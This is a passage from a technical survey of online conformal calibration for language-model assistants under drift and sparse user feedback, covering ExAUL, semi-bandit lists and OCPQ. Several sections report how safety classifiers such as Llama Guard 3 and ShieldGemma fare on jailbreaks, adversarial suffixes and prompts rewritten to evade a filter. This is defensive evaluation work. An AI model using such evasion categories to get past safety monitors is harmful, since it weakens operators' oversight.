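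Reweighting also needs some relevant calibration data. If a company launches a product that none of the calibration questions mention, no choice of weights can make those questions represent it. Hu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the density ratio has an upper limit. Their bound on the gap between the actual error rate and the target also depends on how much the mix changes in total. The bound shrinks over time if the changes become rarer or smaller, but not if the mix keeps changing at a constant rate.

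Under covariate drift, even rough weights can help, as they did when Lin and colleagues moved thresholds between subjects. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a test that calibrated on easier medical questions and then moved to harder ones. A small classifier estimated the density ratio from the prompt and response lengths and a summary of the model's self-consistency. Reweighting brought coverage closer to the target within groups of answers defined by their risk of false claims, while keeping a similar share of the claims.

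### When reweighting stopped working without warning

Using many more features can make the weights useless. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a system that detects a change in the prompts and then reweights the calibration data. The safety classifiers, which decide whether a prompt is harmful, included two small models based on DeBERTa and Text-Moderation and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

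Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The five kinds of new prompts were paraphrases, prompts in Singlish, harmful requests inside long texts, known jailbreaks, and prompts with suffixes designed to fool a classifier. Each combination was tested with 20 random orders and two window sizes, for a total of 800 tests.

The detector compares the classifier's latest scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. For every cut-off, it calculates the share of scores below the cut-off in each group, and raises an alarm if the largest difference is too big. For example, if 90% of the earlier scores but only 50% of the latest ones are below 0.1, the difference at that cut-off is 0.4.

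In 86.8% of the tests, the detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 tests, so the remaining tests failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The slowest combination, Llama Guard on Singlish prompts, took 94 prompts on average across both window sizes.

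These results are for an abrupt change from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which is easier to spot than a gradual decline in accuracy. When Leong tested the DeBERTa detector on more varied harmless traffic, including creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold using similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Detection was more successful than adaptation. The table shows coverage for paraphrased harmful prompts, with a target of 90%.

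| Classifier | Before the change | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

In Leong's study, reweighting helped DeBERTa on paraphrases and on jailbreaks, where coverage rose from 82.5% to 98.5%. It added only two percentage points on prompts with suffixes designed to fool DeBERTa. The other three classifiers gained at most ten points on any of these three kinds of prompts.

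The cause was how the system estimated the density ratio. It trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions and only a few hundred prompts, the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It rated every old prompt as unlike the new ones, so they all got the same minimum weight, and reweighting with equal weights has almost no effect. The system produced no error message, but an operator could have found the problem by checking whether the weights differed.

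Shortening the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this for the two larger classifiers on jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became equal again. Leong did not repeat the coverage test on the other kinds of prompts.

The improved coverage may not lead to better decisions. A safety classifier has only two possible labels, so a prediction set that contains both is always correct but doesn't help the operator decide. The system treats such a set as an abstention, and Leong did not measure how often this happened. All the calibration prompts were harmless, and all the prompts after the change counted as harmful. Old harmless prompts provide little evidence about how a classifier errs on harmful ones, however they are weighted.

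### From benchmark labels to users' verdicts

Across these studies, updating can greatly reduce the damage from a change in the questions, at least when reliable labels are available. MARGIN cut the calibration error by more than 50 percentage points on the hardest programming problems, and ACI kept its overall error rate near the target in every test of PromptShift-CRC. More complex additions, such as similarity weights, helped less than the basic update.

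The labels in these studies were much more complete than the feedback a help assistant gets. In the main MARGIN tests, every usable answer from every model got a verdict before the next problem. Calibration became much worse when only the selected model's answer got one. PromptShift-CRC received a score after each round, even if the system would have abstained. CoFact needs no verdicts after launch, but it relies on calibration answers with a label for every claim.

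Rare verdicts would also slow the adaptation. If only 5% of a model's answers received a verdict, it would take about 2,600 rounds to collect 130 verdicts, roughly the number each model supplied on BigCodeBench, and the questions might have changed again by then.

The labels also came from sources that judge answers differently than users do. A software test applies the same standard to every program, while a user may not notice an error until much later. WildChat+ is the only one of these datasets that keeps real users' prompts in their original order, but its labels came from an automated comparison with Wikipedia. In one example, Hu and colleagues count it as a success that CoFact removed the claim that the code editor Visual Studio Code is open-source. Microsoft publishes the underlying code under an open-source license but distributes the finished program under its own terms, so two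 knowledgeable users could disagree about whether that claim is true.

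## What can be learned when users judge only the answer they were shown?

Users can't judge an answer that the system withheld, so an operator may never notice that the threshold for showing answers is too strict. The operator will soon notice if it is too lenient, because wrong answers reach users and some users complain.

### How a threshold gets stuck

Suppose the assistant shows an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The threshold rises by 0.045 after a wrong answer and falls by 0.005 after a right one, as in quantile tracking with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05. Suppose also that the model's confidence never exceeds 0.95. If the threshold is 0.92 and the next answer shown is wrong, the threshold rises to 0.965. The assistant then withholds every answer, so users give no more verdicts and the threshold stays at 0.965. The proof for adaptive conformal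 inference (ACI) avoids this problem only by assuming a verdict in every round.

A less extreme threshold causes the same problem on part of the scale. With a threshold of 0.75, the operator has no verdicts on answers scored between 0.60 and 0.75. If better documentation makes those answers right 95% of the time, the feedback will not show it. A Platt calibrator can extend its curve from the higher scores to the lower ones, but the extension is a guess because there is no recent data in that range.

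To learn from users about the withheld answers, the system has to show some of them. This exploration exposes users to extra errors. Suppose the system gets 1,000 questions, answers 600 of them and makes 30 errors, for a selective risk of 5%. Of the 400 answers it withholds, 40% would have been wrong. If it shows one in 20 of these at random, users see 20 more answers, about eight of them wrong, and selective risk rises to 38/620, or 6.1%. The operator gets 20 verdicts, enough to estimate the error rate among withheld answers to within about 11 percentage points.

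### Treating each threshold as a bet

Choosing what to explore is a bandit problem, named after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) treats each threshold as a machine. In each round, its method, ExAUL, draws a threshold at random from a grid that runs from 0, which shows every answer, to 1, which shows none. It shows the answer if its score is high enough, then changes the odds of drawing each threshold in later rounds.

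The changes depend on a loss that combines errors and abstentions. If α is the target error rate and λ sets the weight on errors, the losses are

$$\text{right answer: } 0, \qquad \text{abstention: } \frac{1+\lambda\alpha}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{wrong answer: } \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Lee and colleagues set λ to the square root of the number of rounds. For 30,000 rounds and a 5% target, λ is 173, and the penalty is 0.055 for an abstention and 0.994 for a wrong answer. A wrong answer therefore carries about 18 times the penalty of an abstention.

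The penalty for an abstention doesn't depend on whether the withheld answer was right, so the system can record it without a user's verdict. This keeps the threshold from getting stuck. Each abstention makes the system slightly less likely to draw a strict threshold, so it eventually draws a lower one, shows an answer and gets a verdict.

The loss makes the system more cautious than the target requires. Showing an answer has a lower expected loss than abstaining only if that answer's chance of being wrong is below α + 1/λ, or 5.6% here. Suppose half of all questions get high-scoring answers with a 2% error rate, and a quarter get medium-scoring answers with an 8% error rate. Showing both groups would give a selective risk of 4%, which is within the target. But at the threshold with the lowest loss, the system withholds the second group, so it answers 50% of questions when it could have answered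 75%.

### How one verdict informs many thresholds

A system that shows only answers scoring at or above a threshold can learn about thresholds it didn't use, unlike a gambler, who learns nothing about the slot machines left unplayed. The system knows the answer's score, so it can work out what every other threshold would have done. If it shows an answer with a score of 0.6, any threshold up to 0.6 would have shown the same answer and received the same verdict. If it withholds the answer, any threshold above 0.6 would have withheld it too. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking.

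Suppose the target is 10%, the stream has 100 rounds, and each of five thresholds has a probability of 0.2. Then λ is 10, and the loss is 0.182 for an abstention and 0.909 for a wrong answer. The model gives its answer a score of 0.6. The table shows how the probabilities change in two cases.

| Threshold | Decision at a score of 0.6 | Before | After showing a wrong answer | After abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
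| 0 | Show | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| 0.25 | Show | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| 0.50 | Show | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| 0.75 | Withhold | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.194 |
| 1 | Withhold | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.194 |

In the first case, the system draws the threshold 0.25, shows the answer and gets a thumbs-down. The loss of 0.909 applies to all three thresholds that would have shown the answer. Their combined probability was 0.6, so inverse probability weighting would divide the loss by 0.6. ExAUL instead divides by a slightly larger number, 0.663, to get 1.37. This underestimates the loss a little but prevents huge corrections when the probability is tiny. The system then multiplies the weight of each of the three thresholds by exp(−η × 1.37), where the step size η is 0.127, and rescales all five weights so that they sum to one.

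In the second case, the system draws 0.75 and abstains, which lowers the weights of the two strict thresholds by a smaller factor. A thumbs-up would have left the table unchanged, since a right answer has no loss. The system becomes more likely to answer only because abstentions have a loss.

Without unlocking, the thumbs-down would have changed only the estimate for the 0.25 threshold. With 1,000 thresholds, the regret bound would be about √1,000, or 32, times larger, so the same guarantee would take roughly 1,000 times as many rounds. Unlocking removes this factor because each score splits the thresholds into only two groups, however many thresholds there are.

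As a side effect of the random draw, one customer may get an answer while another who asks the same question a minute later is referred to a human agent.

### From regret to selective risk

An operator wants a limit on errors rather than on regret, and the loss connects the two. Let N be the number of answers shown in T rounds, and let V, the surplus of errors, be the number of wrong answers shown minus αN. Selective risk meets the target α when V is zero or less.

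The system's total loss is

$$\frac{(T-N) + \lambda\,(V + \alpha T)}{1+\lambda}.$$

A threshold of 1 always abstains, so its total loss is (T + λαT)/(1 + λ). The system's loss exceeds this by (λV − N)/(1 + λ), and this difference can't be larger than the regret R. Rearranging gives

$$V \le \frac{(1+\lambda)R + N}{\lambda}.$$

Lee and colleagues prove a bound of this form for any learning algorithm that uses their loss. If λ = √T and the regret grows no faster than √T, then the surplus also grows no faster than √T, so the surplus per round shrinks toward zero. The result holds for any sequence of questions, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing the system's past decisions.

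For ExAUL with H thresholds, the regret is at most

$$4\sqrt{T\ln H} + \left(1+\sqrt{\frac{T}{\ln H}}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 rounds, the leading term is 1,821, or 0.061 per round. That alone is larger than a target of 0.05. Adding the other terms at 95% confidence raises the limit on the surplus to 0.075 per round.

These figures count every question, including those the system declined to answer. If the system answers half of them, the limit per answer is almost twice as large, and the proof allows a selective risk of up to 19% when the target is 5%. Reducing the leading term to 0.01 takes 1.1 million rounds.

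The bound also does not rule out unnecessary abstention on a stream of this length. If the model were always right and the system abstained 30,000 times, its regret would be 1,664, which is below the bound of 2,068. On a longer stream, the bound would rule out this case.

ExAUL can also be slow to recover from a bad period because it doesn't discount old losses. Suppose half the model's answers are wrong for 1,000 rounds, and then a repair makes every answer correct. By the time of the repair, the total loss of a threshold that shows every answer is 442 higher than that of one that withholds every answer. The gap then shrinks by only 0.055 per round, so it takes about 8,000 rounds of correct answers to close. A rule that gives more weight to recent losses, as DtACI does, might recover faster, but it would need its own guarantee for this kind of feedback.

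### ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on answers from GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each answer by its consistency with five other answers sampled from the same model. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contains real search queries and is harder for both models.

The table shows selective risk after 30,000 rounds of Natural Questions with a target of 20%.

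| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit method without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Same loss, with verdicts on withheld answers too | 16.6% | 17.2% |

On the original stream, the method met its target only with unlocking. When Lee and colleagues extended the stream to three million rounds by repeating the questions, they found that the method without unlocking needed roughly that many rounds to control its selective risk reliably. The actual results were also far better than the proven bound, as expected, since the bound covers every possible sequence.

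ExAUL adapted to several kinds of drift. When the stream switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, selective risk jumped under the method without unlocking but stayed under control with ExAUL. After a switch from general questions to medical exam questions, ExAUL stayed close to the target by abstaining more often. It also adapted when the researchers replaced half the confidence scores with random numbers, but again abstained more often. When they changed the scoring method halfway through, selective risk was not always below the target after 30,000 rounds, but it came closer after 180,000.

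In another test, GPT-5.4-mini played an opponent that saw which answers the system had withheld and picked questions to cause as many mistakes as possible. It first asked only hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain more and so make fewer errors. It then switched to a mix of hard questions on which the model was overconfident and easy ones on which it was underconfident. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target over 15,000 rounds. The opponent knew that the system was learning but not which algorithm or score it used, so this was not the worst case that the proof covers.

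The experiment most like a help assistant was a simulated dialogue. GPT-5.4-mini asked up to ten questions about a passage before moving on to another, GPT-5.4 answered, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. With ExAUL, selective risk fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 rounds, still above the 10% target. Without abstention, it stayed at around 19%.

### When the target is out of reach

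The mix of questions affected how well ExAUL met its target. Lee and colleagues ran streams of 60,000 rounds with a target of 10% and varied the shares of questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In the steady streams, each round drew at random from one of the two sets. In the others, all the TriviaQA questions came first.

| Stream and model | 20% harder questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
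| Steady, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Steady, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| One switch, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| One switch, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the difficulty of the questions rather than to a failure of the learner. Selective risk within each set hardly depended on the mix, staying at roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Still, 13.8% exceeds the 10% an operator asked for, and people who ask the harder kind of question get about twice the target error rate even when the overall rate looks acceptable.

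GPT-5.4's confidence score was probably part of the problem. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of its answers tied for the highest score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate tied answers, so on these questions alone the only way to meet a 10% error target is to abstain every time. More verdicts would not help, because the operator would need a score that distinguishes between the tied answers.

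Selective risk can mislead when a system mostly abstains. Suppose a system with a 10% target shows 20 answers while it is still learning, gets five wrong and then abstains for the rest of the year. Its selective risk stays at 25%, although it made only three more errors than the target allows. The proof bounds the number of excess errors, so an operator should track that number and the share of questions answered as well as selective risk.

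ExAUL's caution was clearest when Lee and colleagues applied it to single claims instead of whole answers. GPT-5.4-nano wrote short responses, split them into 3,528 claims and judged each one. The target was a 30% share of false claims among those kept. ExAUL kept only 32% of the claims, and 25% of those were false. The version that got verdicts on every claim was stricter, keeping 26%, of which 21% were false. Both were more cautious than the target required, as one would expect from a loss that rejects any claim whose own risk is too high.

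Every answer shown in these experiments got an immediate verdict, but most real users give none. On the two question sets, the verdicts came from another model, GPT-5.4-nano, which was given the reference answers. It disagreed with human judges on 8.3% of about 4,300 responses to Natural Questions, which is higher than the 5% error rate that some of the tests aimed for.

### Lists of documents

Some systems show several answers instead of one. A customer searching a company's help pages might see several results and click the right one, or report that none fits. This is semi-bandit feedback, because the customer identifies the right page only if it is on the list.

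A list can go wrong in much the same way as a threshold for showing answers. Say each page gets a relevance score, the list includes every page above a cut-off, and the right page's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0.10 gives the desired 90% coverage. Suppose the operator then recomputes the cut-off each month from successful searches only. In those searches the right page scored between 0.10 and 1, so the cut-off that keeps 90% of them is 0.19, which reduces coverage of all searches to 81%. After five such updates coverage is down to 53%, but the operator's data contain no misses.

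*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) solves this for a stable stream, in which searches are independent draws from one distribution. The method starts with a list of every document and shortens it as evidence accumulates. When a list misses the right document, the method records that document's score as equal to the cut-off. The exact score remains unknown, but the method needs only the share of low scores, which this keeps correct. The cut-off can only rise, so it never returns to a range where the records are incomplete.

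The method also adds a safety margin to the estimated miss rate. In a stream planned for T searches, the margin after t searches is √(ln T / t). With 10,000 searches and a target miss rate of 10%, the margin exceeds the whole target for about the first 920 searches, so each of those customers gets a list of every document. By the end, the margin has shrunk to 0.03 and the method aims for a miss rate of about 7%. Exploration still inconveniences customers, but they have to read long lists instead of seeing wrong answers.

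In exchange, the guarantee is stronger than ACI's. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, every list contains all the documents that the ideal list would, so coverage meets the target in each round, not just on average. In tests on document retrieval, image recognition and auction prices, Ge and colleagues found that the sets approached the ideal size while keeping their coverage. A version of ACI that updated its record of scores only when the set contained the right label fell short of its target coverage.

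Quantile tracking doesn't need the missing scores, but Ge and colleagues found that it did much worse with the model's raw scores than with probabilities.

A cut-off that can only rise is a serious weakness under drift, because the lists can't grow longer again if customers start to ask harder questions. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a stable stream and treats each cut-off as a machine in a bandit problem, much as ExAUL does.

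Here too, one user's response gives information about several cut-offs. Suppose four documents score 0.52, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.05, and the possible cut-offs are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40. The system draws 0.20 and lists the first two documents. If the user picks the second, that choice shows that 0.05 would also have succeeded and 0.40 would have failed. If the user rejects both, 0.40 would also have failed, but the result for 0.05 remains unknown. The method then gives 0.05 an optimistic estimate, which makes longer lists more likely in later rounds.

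Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the miss rate, but it is much weaker than ExAUL's because it grows with the number of cut-offs. In their main test, with 200 cut-offs, 50,000 rounds and a target miss rate of 15%, one term of the bound alone is about 0.36. Their loss also penalizes a miss far more than a long list, and the penalty for length shrinks as the stream gets longer. On a long enough stream, the cut-off with the lowest loss therefore never misses, even if it lists nearly everything.

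The method did better in practice than this suggests. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, its miss rate approached the 15% target whether the scoring stayed the same or changed over time. The method by Ge and colleagues approached the target in the stable test but not in the changing one, where its miss rate kept falling. MVP, which received the right label in every round, had the smallest sets. In a second test, which predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections, the new method missed less often than the target allowed and produced larger sets than the other methods on the stable stream. Neither test involved language models or documents.

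### When only one model gets a verdict

A system that asks several models and acts on one answer has the same problem when choosing between models. If the calibrator underrates a model, the system doesn't choose it, so it gets no verdicts that could correct the mistake. The system does choose overrated models, so verdicts on their answers soon reveal the mistake.

Armstrong measured the damage with MARGIN, which learns a separate confidence correction for each model. All nine models got verdicts on the first set of questions. Then, on each question in the second set, only the model with the highest corrected confidence got a verdict. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) over all the models' answers, in percentage points.

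| Switch | Every model judged | Only the selected model judged |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 13.0 | 46.5 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 11.9 | 41.8 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K to MATH | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| HumanEval, stricter tests | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On the two switches to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's error rose by 30 to 34 points, undoing more than half of its improvement over raw confidence. The changes in the last two rows were too small to be conclusive. Other calibrators also got worse. After the switch from HumanEval, online Platt scaling's error rose from 15.3 to 55.5, and MARGIN still had the lowest error.

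Armstrong explains that models the system seldom selects can't refresh their estimates. But much of the rise in calibration error may come from having fewer verdicts. BigCodeBench supplied 144 questions, so the nine models shared at most 144 verdicts, or an average of 16 each, compared with about 130 each when every model was judged. Each verdict reduces the weight of MARGIN's old estimate by 4%. If the error carried over from HumanEval fades at that rate, its average over the test would be about four times as large with 16 verdicts as with 130. The measured error after the switch from HumanEval was 3.6 times as large. A test that gave each model 16 verdicts on randomly chosen questions would show how much of the rise comes from the way the system selects models.

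Armstrong suggests exploration and occasional checks of the other models' answers as remedies, but he did not test any. Feedback on the answer a user saw could also help to judge the other models' answers. On a multiple-choice question, a thumbs-up for option B shows that every model that chose B was right and every other model was wrong, while a thumbs-down shows only that the models that chose B were wrong. This works less well for code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. But an operator who has automatic tests for a program can run them on every model's answer, including those that no user saw.

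## What can be done when most answers are never judged?

Most users never rate the answers they see. Suppose a help assistant gets verdicts on 5% of its prediction sets, and 10% of the judged sets miss the correct answer. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if every unjudged set contains the correct answer, to 95.5%, if none does. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) proves that the data alone can't narrow this range. The range shrinks to 10% if the chance of a verdict doesn't depend on whether the set contains the correct answer. An operator can ensure this by choosing at random which sets to check. The verdicts are then representative, and the only remaining problem is their small number.

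### Lazy and slow teachers

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes a mail-sorting centre where a program reads postcodes and a human teacher supplies the correct ones. If the teacher labels every envelope, the program is pointless. A "lazy" teacher labels only some envelopes, such as every tenth. A "slow" teacher labels envelopes after a delay, perhaps once local post offices have reported mistakes.

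How lazy can the teacher be? Nouretdinov and Vovk (2003), in *Criterion of calibration for Transductive Confidence Machine with limited feedback*, found the exact condition for conformal predictors that break ties at random. Let $n_k$ be the round in which the k-th label arrives. The long-run error rate is certain to approach the target if

$$\frac{n_k}{n_{k-1}} \to 1.$$

If this condition fails, at least one such predictor misses the target. Labelling every tenth round meets the condition. So does labelling rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, although this gives only 1,000 labels in the first million rounds and the share of rounds labelled keeps falling. Labelling rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not meet it.

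The reason is that the predictor learns nothing between labels, so if its past labels happen to give it a high chance of error, that chance persists until the next label. The proof therefore weights each label by the number of rounds it covers. It requires the sum of the squared gaps between labels, divided by the square of the total number of rounds, to shrink to zero. After k labels, this ratio is 1/k when every tenth round is labeled and about 4/(3k) when the labeled rounds are the square numbers. For the doubling schedule it stays near 1/3, because the latest gap always makes up about half the stream.

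A lazy teacher, who labels only some rounds, also weakens the guarantee. When the teacher labels every round, errors are independent and each round has exactly the target probability of an error, but with fewer labels only the long-run error rate is certain, so errors may cluster.

The theorem assumes that the labelling schedule doesn't depend on the data and that rounds are independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. It therefore doesn't cover drift. On the square-number schedule, labels near the millionth round are about 2,000 rounds apart, so a change in the distribution could go unnoticed for a long time.

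### Dividing by the chance of a verdict

ACI and quantile tracking can cope with drift, and both can leave the threshold unchanged until the next verdict arrives. This holds the miss rate at the target on judged rounds, but not always on unjudged ones. Suppose half of all questions are about billing and half are technical, and staff check 50% of the billing rounds but only 5% of the technical ones. If 8% of billing sets and 30% of technical sets miss, the miss rate among judged rounds is 10%. A threshold with a 10% target would settle there, although the miss rate over all rounds is 19%.

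Inverse probability weighting corrects this imbalance. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, applied it to quantile tracking for robots that learn from a human expert's occasional corrections. If round t has a verdict, the threshold becomes

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\eta}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where $p_t$ is the chance that this round would get a verdict. Otherwise the threshold stays the same. In the example, a billing verdict counts twice and a technical one 20 times, so each topic has its proper influence.

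The division keeps the threshold's average movement per round the same as with full verdicts, but the threshold now moves in a few large jumps. At a step size of 0.05 and a target of 10%, a miss normally raises the threshold by 0.045. If only 1% of rounds get a verdict, a miss raises it by 4.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a single miss that takes the threshold from 0.70 to 5.20 makes every set contain every candidate. Nine successes, which take about 900 rounds, bring the threshold back to 0.70. Two more push it below zero, where every set is empty.

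The operator can avoid these jumps by making the step size 100 times smaller, but then the threshold also adapts 100 times more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant chance p, the gap between the expected error rate and the target is at most

$$\frac{1 + \eta/p}{\eta T}.$$

| Rounds with a verdict | Step size | Rise after a judged miss | Average rise over 10 rounds if 30% of sets miss | Bound after 10,000 rounds |
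|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.21 |

The third row has a much better bound than the fourth, but it gets there by alternating between full and empty sets.

Zhao and colleagues' bound on the actual error rate can hold only on average over the random verdicts, although they state it for every run. An unlucky run may go a long time without verdicts and keep a bad threshold throughout. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) prove the weaker, average version in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*.

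If every round has the same chance of a verdict, the division only makes the step size larger and isn't needed to remove bias. Tu and Giesecke prove that a version of ACI without it still brings the average miss rate over all rounds to the target, as long as its largest possible set misses less often than the target allows. Their bound is inversely proportional to the verdict rate, so at a 1% rate the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds as it would if every round got a verdict.

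Zhao and colleagues compared updates with and without the division on Amazon stock prices. They revealed 10% of the prices and aimed for 90% coverage. At the largest of three step sizes, both versions had similar coverage, but the intervals were much wider with the division. At the two smaller step sizes, the version with the division kept the desired coverage with narrow intervals.

### Using other evidence between verdicts

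When verdicts are rare, an operator can make more use of prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues start with a rough guess about how scores are distributed and use it to set how far the threshold moves. The method takes smaller steps where many scores are expected, because a small change in the threshold there has a large effect on the miss rate, and larger steps where few are expected. The long-run guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong, though a bad guess can loosen the bound.

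The method was tested on locating devices in three buildings from wireless signal strength. The chance of a verdict was 50% in the first building, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Over 2,400 rounds, the miss rate approached the 10% target, and the total pinball loss was lower than with the plain weighted update. A competing method that used the same kind of guess but had no coverage guarantee ended with a miss rate above the target.

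A related stream whose outcomes are known at once can also provide evidence. Tu and Giesecke predicted hourly returns for 100 US stocks, revealing the outcomes in only 20% of rounds. They calculated each threshold from the latest errors on 395 other stocks, giving more weight to similar stocks, and used ACI to adjust the level when an outcome arrived. They aimed for 90% coverage. The results below are for the tenth of stocks with the worst coverage.

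| Method | Coverage for the worst tenth |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, no updates | 63.6% |
| Similarity weights only | 77.2% |
| ACI updates only | 81.3% |
| Both | 84.8% |

The weights helped most when outcomes were rarest. Similarity weights added little in Opoku and Banahene's tests on language models, but those tests supplied a score after every round and applied the weights to old scores rather than fresh ones. A help assistant could borrow evidence this way only if it had a counterpart to the other stocks, such as a similar product whose answers staff check every day.

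### Buying labels instead of waiting for them

Some systems receive no feedback on their own answers. A safety monitor, for example, may classify a prompt itself or pass it to a human reviewer, and only the reviewer's decisions provide labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case called OCPQ. In each round, the system shows a prediction set or requests the correct label, but never both.

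With a small fixed probability ε, OCPQ requests a label. Otherwise it draws a threshold m from a grid between 0 and 1 and shows every candidate whose probability is within m of the highest. At m = 0 it shows only the top candidate, and at m = 1 it shows them all.

The method uses a reward to learn which thresholds to prefer. The reward is 0 for a label request or a set that omits the correct answer, and 1 − m(1 − β) for a set that contains it, where β is roughly the coverage the operator wants. Smaller thresholds therefore receive a higher reward, but only when the set contains the correct answer.

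A label reveals what every threshold would have earned, including those the system has never used. OCPQ estimates each reward R as

$$\hat R = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{1-R}{\varepsilon} & \text{if it requested a label,} \\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose ε is 1% and β is 0.9. The candidates A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.52, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.05, and the label shows that B is correct.

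| Threshold | Set | Reward | Estimate after this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | −99 |
| 0.2 | A, B | 0.98 | −1 |
| 0.4 | A, B | 0.96 | −3 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C, D | 0.94 | −5 |
| 0.8 | A, B, C, D | 0.92 | −7 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | −9 |

The estimates do not resemble the rewards, but they are correct on average. For the threshold 0.2, the estimate is −1 in 1% of rounds and 1 in the other 99%, which averages 0.98.

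OCPQ adds up each threshold's estimates and is more likely to choose thresholds with higher totals. In a stream of a million rounds, it uses a step size of 0.00013, so this label lowers the weight of threshold 0 by 1.3% and that of every other threshold by about 0.1% or less. The small step size keeps an estimate of −99 from changing the weights drastically, but it also means learning takes many labels.

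### How many labels the guarantee needs

More requests make the estimates more accurate but leave more rounds without a prediction set. With εT labels, the estimation error is on the order of 1/√(εT). Requests reduce coverage by ε, because OCPQ counts each one as a miss. The two losses balance when ε is $T^{-1/3}$. With |M| thresholds, Skalse and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected coverage} \ge \beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln |M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

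The table shows the result for six thresholds.

| Rounds | Share of rounds with a request | Labels | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 37 points |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 464 | 17 points |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 3.7 points |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.37 points |

To guarantee 90% over a million rounds, an operator has to set β to about 0.937. One percentage point of the difference comes from the requests and the rest from learning.

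No method can improve on this rate in general when the sets it shows produce no feedback. The proof allows any kind of drift, but it assumes that the stream doesn't react to the system's decisions. A user who rewrites a prompt after a refusal breaks that assumption. The guarantee limits only misses, so the sets may be larger than necessary.

In practice, coverage often exceeds β and the sets are larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the requested labels and changes β to compensate. If the target is 90% and estimated coverage so far is 94%, it sets β to 0.86 for the next period, which is as long as all the earlier ones combined. In tests on image classifiers, this brought coverage closer to the target.

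### OCPQ on rewritten safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues also tested OCPQ on DistilBERT, a small language model, which classified prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained the model on ordinary prompts and then gave it prompts rewritten to get past a safety filter. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 78.5% for ordinary prompts and 59.1% for rewritten ones.

The online tests used 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 rewritten ones as separate streams. OCPQ requested labels in about 5% of rounds, roughly 420 labels for the ordinary prompts and 345 for the rewritten ones. Coverage stayed above the proven minimum on both streams, but the sets had to be larger for the rewritten prompts.

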